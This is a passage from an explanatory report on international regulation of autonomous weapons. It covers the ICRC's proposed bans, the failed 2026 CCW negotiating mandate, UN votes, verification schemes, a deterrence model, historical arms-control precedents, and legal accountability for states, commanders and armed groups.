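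The ban on weapons aimed at people would be new law. In August 2026, the ICRC suggested wording that covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. Besides the difficulty of recognising surrender, the ICRC worries that police forces would adopt these weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify them. Human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort, and a weapon can't determine whether that condition is met by matching a person to a target profile.

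A ban on drones that attack people without a crew's approval would deprive armies of a useful weapon, because soldiers on foot are among the most common targets in war. In a strip of front line that civilians fled months ago, almost everyone such a drone found would be a combatant, but some people there would be wounded, surrendering or medics, all of whom the law protects. Armies could still use drones whose crews approve each human target, so the ban would restrict them most where heavy jamming disrupts the link between crew and drone.

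The ban wouldn't protect people inside military vehicles. The brigade's drone could kill three soldiers in a launcher but not a soldier standing beside it. This distinction makes more sense if the aim is to reduce mistakes, because a launcher remains a lawful target, while whether a person is one can change in seconds. It looks arbitrary if the objection is to machines killing people at all.

**The restrictions** would apply to everything else. States would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, use the weapons only where no civilians are present, and keep a person able to supervise and intervene. The ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would rule out a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, which is often a lawful target and a high priority for armies. The December 2025 draft included this limit on targets,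 but it had been removed by July.

The brigade's drone would meet the rule on targets and, in an empty desert, could meet the rule on civilians. Supervision would be harder, because a strict version of the proposal would require the drone to break off as soon as jamming cut the radio.

On August 25 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their 2023 joint appeal, which had set a deadline of 2026. They warned of a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The September report, adopted ten days later, didn't satisfy the ICRC on this point or on several others.

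### The November 2026 conference

The parties' Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, with only five days scheduled. At the start, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (organisations and non-member states that attend without a say in decisions). Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that this disrupted a conference at which governments were already under pressure to start binding negotiations.

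The main question was what the expert group should do next. The table combines the positions states took in September and at the conference.

| State or group | Next step it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a binding protocol within one year |
| France | Preferably negotiate, but would accept another mandate if it had consensus |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
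| United States | Voluntary norms; a mandate of several years with more meetings, technical subgroups and exchanges about national practice |
| India | More deliberation, including on how states apply the agreed elements at home |
| Russia | Further discussion; no new restrictions, and each state chooses its form of human control |

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement for 42 states ready to negotiate on the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 by the following August, 66 of them CCW parties (2026), and 98 halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The figure of 98 isn't quite comparable because, according to Jurist, it includes states that were merely open to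 a binding instrument.

Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that funds efforts to secure a treaty, followed the mandate as its wording changed:

1. Early in the week, most states backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".
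3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. That night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 am on Saturday, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
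6. By 3:30 am, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

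Accounts differ on who was to blame. The Guardian stressed Russian objections, while Jurist and Løvold also held the United States responsible. Both countries opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But Løvold mentions only Russia rejecting the final night's 2 am draft, which had already left the legal status open. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States would probably have accepted a somewhat stronger text than Russia would, but not a commitment to a treaty.

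The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the group must now produce an instrument, not only elements of one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the group will work under the same consensus rule, with the same opponents and without an agreed legal form. Even if every party accepted a binding protocol at the end of 2028, it would need 20 ratifications, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2030.

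### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and no state has a veto there. It has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Who opposed | Abstainers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, Belarus, India, Mali | China, Israel, Turkey |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea | India, Israel, Turkey |
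| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Included the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea | China, Turkey |

The resolutions were mild. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York. The third urged the CCW parties to complete their set of elements with a view to future negotiations.

The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The Pentagon's 2023 directive stayed in force throughout, so the switch reflected a new administration's attitude to international rules rather than a change in how the American military was supposed to use its weapons.

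None of these votes binds any state, even those that voted in favour. The UN Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations to states but leaves binding decisions on peace and security to the Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto. Governments also know that a yes vote has few consequences for them, and some of the 164 would hesitate over a treaty that required them to withdraw a weapon.

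The Assembly, unlike the CCW, can start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished text by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. But the treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia has not joined.

### Should supporters of a treaty leave the CCW?

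Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to pursue rules elsewhere. They could work through the General Assembly, or a group of willing states could negotiate separately.

Willing governments can agree on a weapons treaty quickly outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but didn't ban them. That October Canada invited other governments to agree on a ban, and they signed one 14 months later. In November 2006 the CCW parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. A group led by Norway began its own talks the following February and had a treaty text by May 2008. The CCW talks on autonomous weapons have already lasted far longer than those two processes combined.

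A separate treaty could also be stronger. Its supporters could restore the limit on weapons that change their own missions, and adopt the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons aimed at people, without Russia's consent. They would also avoid the risk that a weak protocol from the current talks "codifies" the most permissive reading of existing law. If an agreed text accepts a commander's choice of the area where a weapon may operate as enough control in every case, lawyers who think the law sometimes requires more will find that harder to argue.

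The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Turkey would probably stay out of such a treaty, and China might too. Their armies' drones matter most. South Korea told the September meeting that rules are practical and effective only if all major states take part. A treaty might still influence countries outside it, but only its members would be bound by the restrictions, and those that fight alongside American forces would face the difficulties they already have with cluster munitions.

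However, staying in the CCW doesn't bind the military powers either. They can block a draft protocol or decline to accept one that passes. Supporters who leave would lose the great powers' participation in the talks, along with the military expertise and shared definitions that come with it. They probably wouldn't lose a Russian signature on a strict rule, since Russia has given no indication that it would ever sign one.

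The number of states willing to move the talks out of the CCW is a more serious obstacle. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against such a move, because competing forums could deepen the divisions between states. France, Britain and Japan also want to work within the CCW. A breakaway process would therefore begin with fewer than the 98 states on the campaigners' list, and might lack most of the European countries that make advanced drones.

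Supporters of a treaty have some leverage because its opponents don't want them to take the talks elsewhere. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, India warned against parallel sets of rules, and the United States asked everyone to prioritize the CCW. The governments that want binding rules could spend the next two years drafting a treaty text, and announce now that they will take it to another forum if the group has no binding protocol by the end of 2028. The threat would matter only if enough of them, including some with capable armies, were willing to sign a treaty without the United States and Russia.

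## How can rival states be held to a rule on human control?

A government will usually follow a rule on human control only if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Inspectors can't confirm in advance that a drone needs a person's approval, but secure records could show afterwards whether someone gave it. Courts and sanctions add some pressure, though not much on a major power at war.

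### What an inspector can't see

The brigade could own both versions of its loitering munition, one that waits for the crew to approve an attack on each vehicle and one that chooses for itself. The two differ only in software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains why inspecting that software wouldn't help much. Armies would consider the inspection far too intrusive, and an army could load a different version after passing it.

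No instrument can measure whether a drone will require human permission to act, which makes a rule on human control harder to inspect than limits on nuclear missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

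A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check than a rule on human control, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But around 40 countries own armed drones, according to Altmann, and they won't give them up soon.

### Records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their scheme relies on a **hash**, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can rebuild the file from the code. With Altmann's later additions, it works as follows:

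1. The control station records the video that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash of that recording with the time of the order to attack.
3. The station sends the code to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The order has to come before the shot.
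4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the codes, while the army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of them and recalculates the codes. If the army has altered a recording, the codes won't match.

The organisation wouldn't need to check many attacks. Suppose it opens a random 5 percent of the records, and the army has let 40 drones attack without approval. If each of those attacks left a record with no operator's order in it, the organisation would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one such record.

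An army that wanted to cheat would therefore use drones without glass boxes. Inspectors could still look for strikes with no matching code. Altmann also suggests watching for reactions too quick for a person, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

The records can't show whether the operator thought about the target, because someone who presses the button after one second still leaves a perfect file. A hash can prove that nobody changed the video after the glass box stored the hash, but not that the video was genuine.

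The brigade's drone is an especially hard case because it destroys its own recorder when it attacks. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station before the attack, but jamming would block the transmission in the cases where an inspector most wants to know what happened. Altmann accepts that the rules for these weapons still need work.

The scheme also assumes a treaty that requires a person to choose every target. Under a looser standard like the American one, an army could instead seal a record of the launch settings: the permitted area, the time window, the type of vehicle and the software version. The sealed record would show that a commander had set limits, but not that the drone obeyed them after the radio failed.

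### Sealed files and signed computations

Armies could use the same technique, which cryptographers call a **commitment**, for facts they want to keep secret until something goes wrong. Before a war, the brigade's government would hand over the hashes of its approved software and test results. If a drone later hit a bus, the government could open those files, and investigators would know that nobody had rewritten them after the accident. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed commitments in 1990 for declaring where NATO and Soviet forces were in Europe.

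A commitment can't reveal a file that the government never sealed, and it can't prove that the drone was running the approved software on the day. Special chips might help prove which software was running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign a certificate of which model produced which output, and more ambitious ones that block forbidden work. A limited version of the certificates already exists, but the paper warns of major technical challenges in making the chips tamper-proof. These proposals are for large-scale AI computing. Protecting a chip in a drone would be harder, because the army that owns the drone could swap the chip for an ordinary one.

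Secrecy is still an obstacle here, but a smaller one than in most arms control. Gubrud and Altmann write that stolen codes would be meaningless to an enemy. But each code has a time stamp, and together these would show how often a unit attacked and at what hours. Inspectors could avoid this by waiting to collect the codes, but that would give the army longer to tamper with the equipment.

### Watching tests and training

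Gubrud and Altmann also argued that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which a state would find difficult to hide. Altmann recommends base visits and observers at manoeuvres, as European states have accepted for their conventional forces.

This argument was stronger in 2013 than it is now. The version of the drone that requires human approval already contains software for finding air-defence vehicles. An army can legally train and test almost everything with the approval step switched on, then remove that step. It can do much of the remaining work in simulation, or at the front, where no foreign observer will be present.

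*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but expects a lack of political will and the loss of secrecy to be large barriers. It adds that inspectors may struggle to look for new weapons without knowing what they will be. Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and thinks that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors managed. Image recognition for a drone needs far less computing power, so counting chips would miss it.

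### Would states accept any of this?

The recent history of arms control is discouraging. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

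Biological weapons may be the closest parallel. States banned them in 1972, but talks on inspections collapsed in 2001. Fujimoto and Benz blame the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. All three factors also apply to drone software.

The UN talks haven't got as far as inspections. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep provisions on traceable and explainable weapons in the September draft. Traceability would help an army investigate itself, but it wouldn't give a rival's inspectors any access.

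States could start by disclosing information voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress must receive an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, as well as notice of any waiver under the US directive. Russia and China currently have to guess at US practice, and armies usually assume the worst. If the Pentagon published a short version of the report, both countries could check it against what they saw on the battlefield instead of having to take it on trust.

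### Does restraint lose to a faster rival?

The main argument against accepting a rule is that human approval slows a weapon down. An autonomous weapon can fire in a fraction of a second, while a crew has to wait for the radio link and then think, which may take minutes. When two equal armies fight, the slower one may lose its target, or lose its own weapons before it can fire. Each government therefore expects the other to stop requiring human approval and has a reason to do so first. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Altmann, who wants a ban, similarly predicts that an arms race will follow as soon as one important state deploys the weapons.

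Speed matters much more for some targets than for others. A ship under missile attack can't wait for human approval, which is why Gubrud and Altmann would exempt supervised defences of that kind from their ban. Waiting for approval makes almost no difference when the target is a bridge, but it could seriously hurt the brigade when the target is a launcher that drives off two minutes after firing. If jamming cuts the radio, a drone that must wait for approval won't attack at all. The argument is therefore strongest for weapons like the brigade's.

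One argument is that states would follow such a rule out of self-interest, because unreliable weapons endanger the side that uses them. Russia and Ukraine both operate air-defence vehicles of the same Soviet design, so a drone that searches for those vehicles could destroy one belonging to its own side. An army facing that risk would want a person to approve attacks even if no treaty required it, at least near its own lines. This argument gets weaker as the software gets better at distinguishing friendly vehicles from enemy ones.

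Mistakes can also start or widen a war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should want its *adversaries* to keep people in control, however little it trusts those people. If two governments both believed this, each could offer to keep people in control in exchange for the other doing the same.

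Governments also keep some limits out of self-interest. Commanders can't plan around drones whose behaviour they can't predict, and a government that wants to use its allies' bases has to consider what those allies will tolerate. But self-interest favours the limits that armies find convenient, which may not be the ones that protect civilians.

### A worked example

In a simple model, two rival states repeatedly decide whether to keep a rule that a person must approve each target. In each round, if both keep the rule, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but the speed argument depends on the same ranking of outcomes.

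If the states met only once, both would break the rule, because each does better by breaking it whatever the other does. Repetition changes their incentives. Suppose a violation is detected with probability *q* in each round, and detection ends restraint for good. Let *d* be the weight a state puts on the next round, so if *d* = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now.

A violation gains one point immediately (4 rather than 3). If the rival finds out, the violator gets 1 rather than 3 in every later round. That loss of 2 points per round is worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

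*q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(2*d*)

With *d* = 0.9, a violator would lose 18 points if exposed, so a detection rate of about 6 percent is enough to deter violations. With *d* = 0.5, the violator would lose only 2 points, so the rate has to be 50 percent. Below *d* = 1/3, even certain detection does not deter violations.

The table adds two complications. In one, a state that makes unapproved attacks loses half a point per round because they cause accidents. In the other, accidents don't occur, but there is a 5 percent chance each round that a state wrongly concludes its rival has cheated.

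| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Detection needed | With accidents | With false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 2% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 9% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 58% |
| 0.33 | 100% | 40% | Restraint fails |

Accidents encourage restraint because they reduce the gain from cheating and make the rule's collapse more harmful. If they lower a state's score by more than one point per round, the state does better by keeping the rule whatever its rival does, so nobody needs inspectors. False alarms weaken restraint. At a rate of 5 percent per round, they end the rule after 20 rounds on average, even if both sides are honest. An inspection scheme that produces false accusations could therefore do more harm than one that misses some cheating.

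The example assumes two equal states, constant payoffs, and permanent punishment. If a government stopped punishing after one round, much of the deterrent would be lost. With *d* = 0.9, the required detection rate would rise from 6 percent to 56 percent. The example also assumes later rounds. A government that expects to lose a war within weeks gives little weight to the future, and if one secret violation could win the war, 4 points is far too low a value for the reward. Verification is therefore most likely to work in peacetime, while states are still deciding what to build.

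### What happened to earlier limits

Under a protocol signed in London in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany all accepted it. The rule put a slow human step before an attack, as a duty to approve each target would. It also forced the submarine to surface, where a merchant ship with a gun could sink it and one with a radio could call for help.

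States stopped following the rule soon after war began. Germany abandoned it in stages from 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Everyone could see the sinkings, so better detection would not have preserved the rule. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had given similar orders. The rule's collapse is the most worrying precedent for a rule on human control, because both rules put the states that follow them at the same kind of disadvantage.

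In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army relied on them. The ban has no inspectors, yet Gubrud and Altmann list it among those that states regularly respect. But armies gave up very little, since they may still use lasers to measure the distance to a target or to dazzle its sensors. Armies would lose more by giving up drones that keep working under jamming.

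The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons, but many states reserved the right to reply in kind. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks but did not use them against each other's armies in battle. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, however, and Japan used it in China, against enemies who couldn't retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation seems to have been a major reason for the restraint between Germany and the Allies. If so, a rule on human control would give less protection to a country whose rival has better drones.

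The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention added inspectors, who by 2023 had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. They also investigated attacks in Syria and concluded that government forces had kept using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013. They could do this because sarin leaves traces in soil and blood, but a crater doesn't show whether a person approved the strike. Even good evidence didn't bring punishment, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN investigation that was assigning blame.

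A treaty can lead states to destroy weapons even if the great powers don't join. The United States, China, Russia and India never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

The ban may have influenced some countries outside it. Amnesty International USA counted 41 countries that had stopped making mines, out of more than 50 that once did. According to Just Security, American forces used a single anti-personnel munition, in Afghanistan in 2002, between 1991 and the policy announcement that disclosed it. But the treaty doesn't explain all of this restraint. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, and Egypt told the UN that its moratorium on production and export dates from the 1980s (UNODA (2025)). Public revulsion at the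 mines probably led to both the treaty and the restraint outside it.

That restraint was also easy to reverse. The Biden administration agreed to send mines to Ukraine in late 2024. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on where American forces may use them and let regional commanders approve their use. The Pentagon (Department of War, 2025) kept the requirement that every mine destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. This partly serves American interests, since American troops may have to cross the same ground a month later.

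Several parties to the Mine Ban Treaty left when they felt threatened. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and that Finland and Poland were to follow in early 2026. All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty. The treaty doesn't permit suspension, and a party can't withdraw while it is at war. The other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension but had no way to stop it.

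The mine ban treaty still has 162 parties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians. Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran laid new anti-personnel mines in the latest reporting period.

A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers would probably follow a similar course. Wan and colleagues favour such a treaty, modelled on the cluster munitions ban, and argue that such standards spread. These standards do spread, but the countries most likely to accept them are those that don't expect to fight a stronger neighbour. Drafters could at least copy the mine ban's rule against withdrawing during a war, and lengthen its six-month notice period to give rivals time to respond.

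### State responsibility

If deterrence fails, the law offers some remedies. Under the law of **state responsibility**, a state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. It must stop any violation and repair the harm.

The use of software makes little difference to this. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that autonomous weapons create an "accountability void" because responsibility is spread over commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers. That is a serious obstacle to putting a person on trial, but a much smaller one to a claim against the state, because all the soldiers involved belong to its armed forces. The claimant still has to show a breach, and there may not have been one if the brigade's commander took every feasible precaution and the drone hit a lorry anyway.

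It is hard to find a court that can rule on a breach, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours, and ordered compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply, and never paid.

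Governments sometimes pay compensation without a court judgment. Iran sued the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two countries settled in 1996 without having to establish whether the crew or the ship's computers were more at fault. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the dead without admitting liability.

States could make such claims easier by agreeing to pay for accidents whether or not anyone was at fault. A 1972 convention already does this for spacecraft, making a state liable for any damage that its space objects cause on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid half. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would spare the lorry driver's family from having to prove what the software did. States would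 be more reluctant to accept it for wartime strikes, because these are far more common than satellite crashes.

### Sanctions and reprisals

The great powers can veto any sanctions in the Security Council, but other governments can act on their own, by freezing assets or restricting trade. Such measures can raise the price of a violation, although years of Western sanctions haven't stopped Russia from making attack drones. (Export controls on the components raise separate problems.)

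A **reprisal** is a normally unlawful act that one side in a war commits to make its enemy obey the law again. Customary law allows reprisals only in response to a serious violation, as a last resort, after a warning and in proportion to the violation, and the decision must come from the top of the government. Additional Protocol I forbids all reprisals against civilians and civilian property, though a few states, including Britain, have reserved some freedom to carry them out.

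These limits affect the worked example, in which each side punishes cheating by abandoning restraint. If a treaty required human approval for every target and one party seriously breached it, the other could probably drop the approval step for attacks on tanks. It would still have to distinguish tanks from buses, because the duty to protect civilians doesn't depend on what the enemy does. If treaty drafters present human control as a humanitarian duty, the victim of a violation has no right to retaliate in kind. They can make the threat of retaliation lawful by presenting the rule as ordinary arms control, but then one violation could end it for everybody.

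### War-crimes trials

A prosecutor usually has to prove what the accused knew or intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the obvious charges are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Knowing a consequence means being aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, so awareness of some risk is not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less demanding and accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

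This is difficult to prove when a machine chose the target and the commander didn't know in advance what it would hit. But the commander may have known how likely a mistake was. Suppose, as before, that the brigade's software mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for an air-defence vehicle, and that the errors are independent.

- **A desert track with five lorries:** the chance of at least one false match is about 5 percent. If the commander checked the area and the drone hits a lorry anyway, this looks like an accident.
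- **A motorway with 500 lorries:** the chance is over 99 percent. A commander who has read the test report and launches anyway can hardly call a false match a surprise, although the defence would still argue that the commander wanted to hit launchers.
- **A commander who never saw the error rate:** there is probably no intent to prove. Suspicion shifts to whoever withheld the report, but an engineer who hid bad results to win a contract didn't necessarily mean to help anyone kill civilians.

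Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes that they knew or should have known about. That doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. Convicting the commander directly becomes easier when mistakes repeat. If the drones have hit three lorries on the same road and the brigade has reported it, the commander decides on a fourth launch knowing about the earlier mistakes. Sealed records could help prove this by showing who had received which reports before the launch.

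Trials are rare for attacks that look like honest mistakes, even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew and their commanders had misidentified the building. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

The strike on the school in Minab, which killed 168 people according to Iranian authorities, raises the same difficulty. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that identifies outdated data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, as the likely cause. If that account is right, the officers believed they were attacking a military compound, and a charge of intentionally attacking civilians would probably fail. A claim against the United States wouldn't require the same proof of intent, since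 it could rest on the failure to check a record more than ten years out of date.

Jurisdiction is a further obstacle because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court. The court can still try their nationals for crimes committed on the territory of a state that has accepted its authority. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, its top general, over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but Russia has not handed them over.

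A country's own courts have the best access to suspects and files, and its legislature could create an offence that is easier to prove. Gubrud and Altmann would require each treaty party to punish violations under national law and to name an accountable operator and commander for every use of force. The legislature could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon outside the limits that reviewers had approved. An officer could then face a court martial for sending a drone over a town when it was approved only for open country, even if the drone hit nothing.

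## Does the law bind non-state armed groups?

International humanitarian law binds a non-state armed group once its fighting amounts to an armed conflict and the group is organised enough to count as a party. Its commanders then have the same duty as army commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful. National rules such as the US directive don't bind the group, though the United States could supply it with drones on condition that the crews follow US procedures.

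Drug gangs and lone attackers usually fall outside humanitarian law, but ordinary criminal law forbids their attacks whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

### When a group becomes a party to a conflict

Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, covers armed conflicts in which at least one side isn't a state. It requires "each Party to the conflict" to treat people humanely if they take no part in the fighting or have stopped fighting. It bans murder, torture and hostage-taking, for example, and requires both sides to care for the wounded. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's 2016 commentary, *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949*, calls it the only provision of humanitarian treaty law that binds worldwide and governs all non-international armed conflicts.

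Whether such a conflict exists is a question of fact, as the ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* explains, so nobody has to declare it or recognise the rebels. Courts judge how intense the violence is by looking at how long and how often the sides fight, what weapons they use, and whether the government has had to send in its army.

It also matters how organised the group is. *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* (Kleffner, 2011) lists the signs of organisation that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for, including a command structure with disciplinary rules, a headquarters, control of territory, access to weapons and recruits, and the ability to plan operations and negotiate a ceasefire. No single sign is essential. A few hundred fighters who obey one commander could qualify, while a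 much larger crowd of rioters would not.

Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on internal conflicts, has more detailed rules but applies less often. According to Sassòli, a specialist in humanitarian law, the state where the fighting takes place must have joined the protocol, its own armed forces must be involved, and the group must control part of the state's territory. Under the protocol, this control must be firm enough for the group to carry out sustained operations and implement the rules. Many rebel groups never hold that much territory, and fighting between armed groups alone doesn't qualify.

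Customary law matters most for a drone attack. Common Article 3 mainly protects people in a party's power and does little to regulate the choice of targets. Additional Protocol II bans attacks on civilians but has no explicit rule on proportionality. The ICRC's study of customary law found that distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply in internal conflicts, so a group must observe them even if it holds no territory.

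### How can a treaty bind a group that never signed it?

Armed groups can't join the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers generally accept that humanitarian law binds them anyway, but disagree about why. Kleffner examined five explanations and found weaknesses in all of them.

The most common explanation is that a government that joins a treaty can create duties for everyone on its territory, including armed groups, just as it can pass criminal laws that apply to people who voted against it. Both sides then have the same rules, but rebels have to obey them because the government they want to overthrow agreed to them. In the 1960s, the National Liberation Front in Vietnam said that treaties signed by others did not bind it. Some lawyers base the state's power on the fighters' nationality instead of the state's territory, which creates another problem when a group includes foreigners whose own countries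 haven't joined the treaty.

Other lawyers start with individual fighters. Courts have long punished people for war crimes, so individuals clearly have duties under humanitarian law. But some duties can only belong to an organisation. Common Article 3 forbids executions without a trial by a properly constituted court, and a single fighter can't set up a court. Similarly, a fighter can look at a picture before approving a drone target, but the group's leaders decide how long to train crews and which software to install.

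A group that governs territory may have to accept the duties of a government. On this view, the group's own claim to represent a country, or part of one, binds it to the law. The argument may appeal to rebels who want foreign recognition, but it doesn't explain why the law binds a group that holds no stable territory, or one that doesn't want to govern because it profits from disorder.

Under customary law, an armed group's duties do not depend on its enemy's consent. In 2005 a UN inquiry into the conflict in Darfur concluded that custom binds insurgents who control territory and are sufficiently organised and stable, because they have a limited legal personality. Kleffner objects that this is circular, since lawyers usually identify a legal person by its rights and duties. Armed groups also have little say in making custom. Liang notes in *The Practice of Non-state Armed Groups* that orthodox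 doctrine bases custom on what states do and accept as law.

Relying on custom alone would also exempt armed groups from treaty rules that haven't become customary. Kleffner's example is the duty to record where mines are laid, which is stricter in the CCW's mine protocol than in customary law. Armed groups could likewise ignore any new rule in a protocol on autonomous weapons until it became customary.

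The remaining explanation for why the law binds armed groups is their **consent**. Many groups have publicly accepted humanitarian rules, and Common Article 3 encourages the parties to a conflict to agree on more of them. A group is probably more likely to keep a promise it made itself. But if consent were necessary, a group could escape all its treaty duties by refusing them. It can also be unclear who has the authority to consent for a group, especially after it splits.

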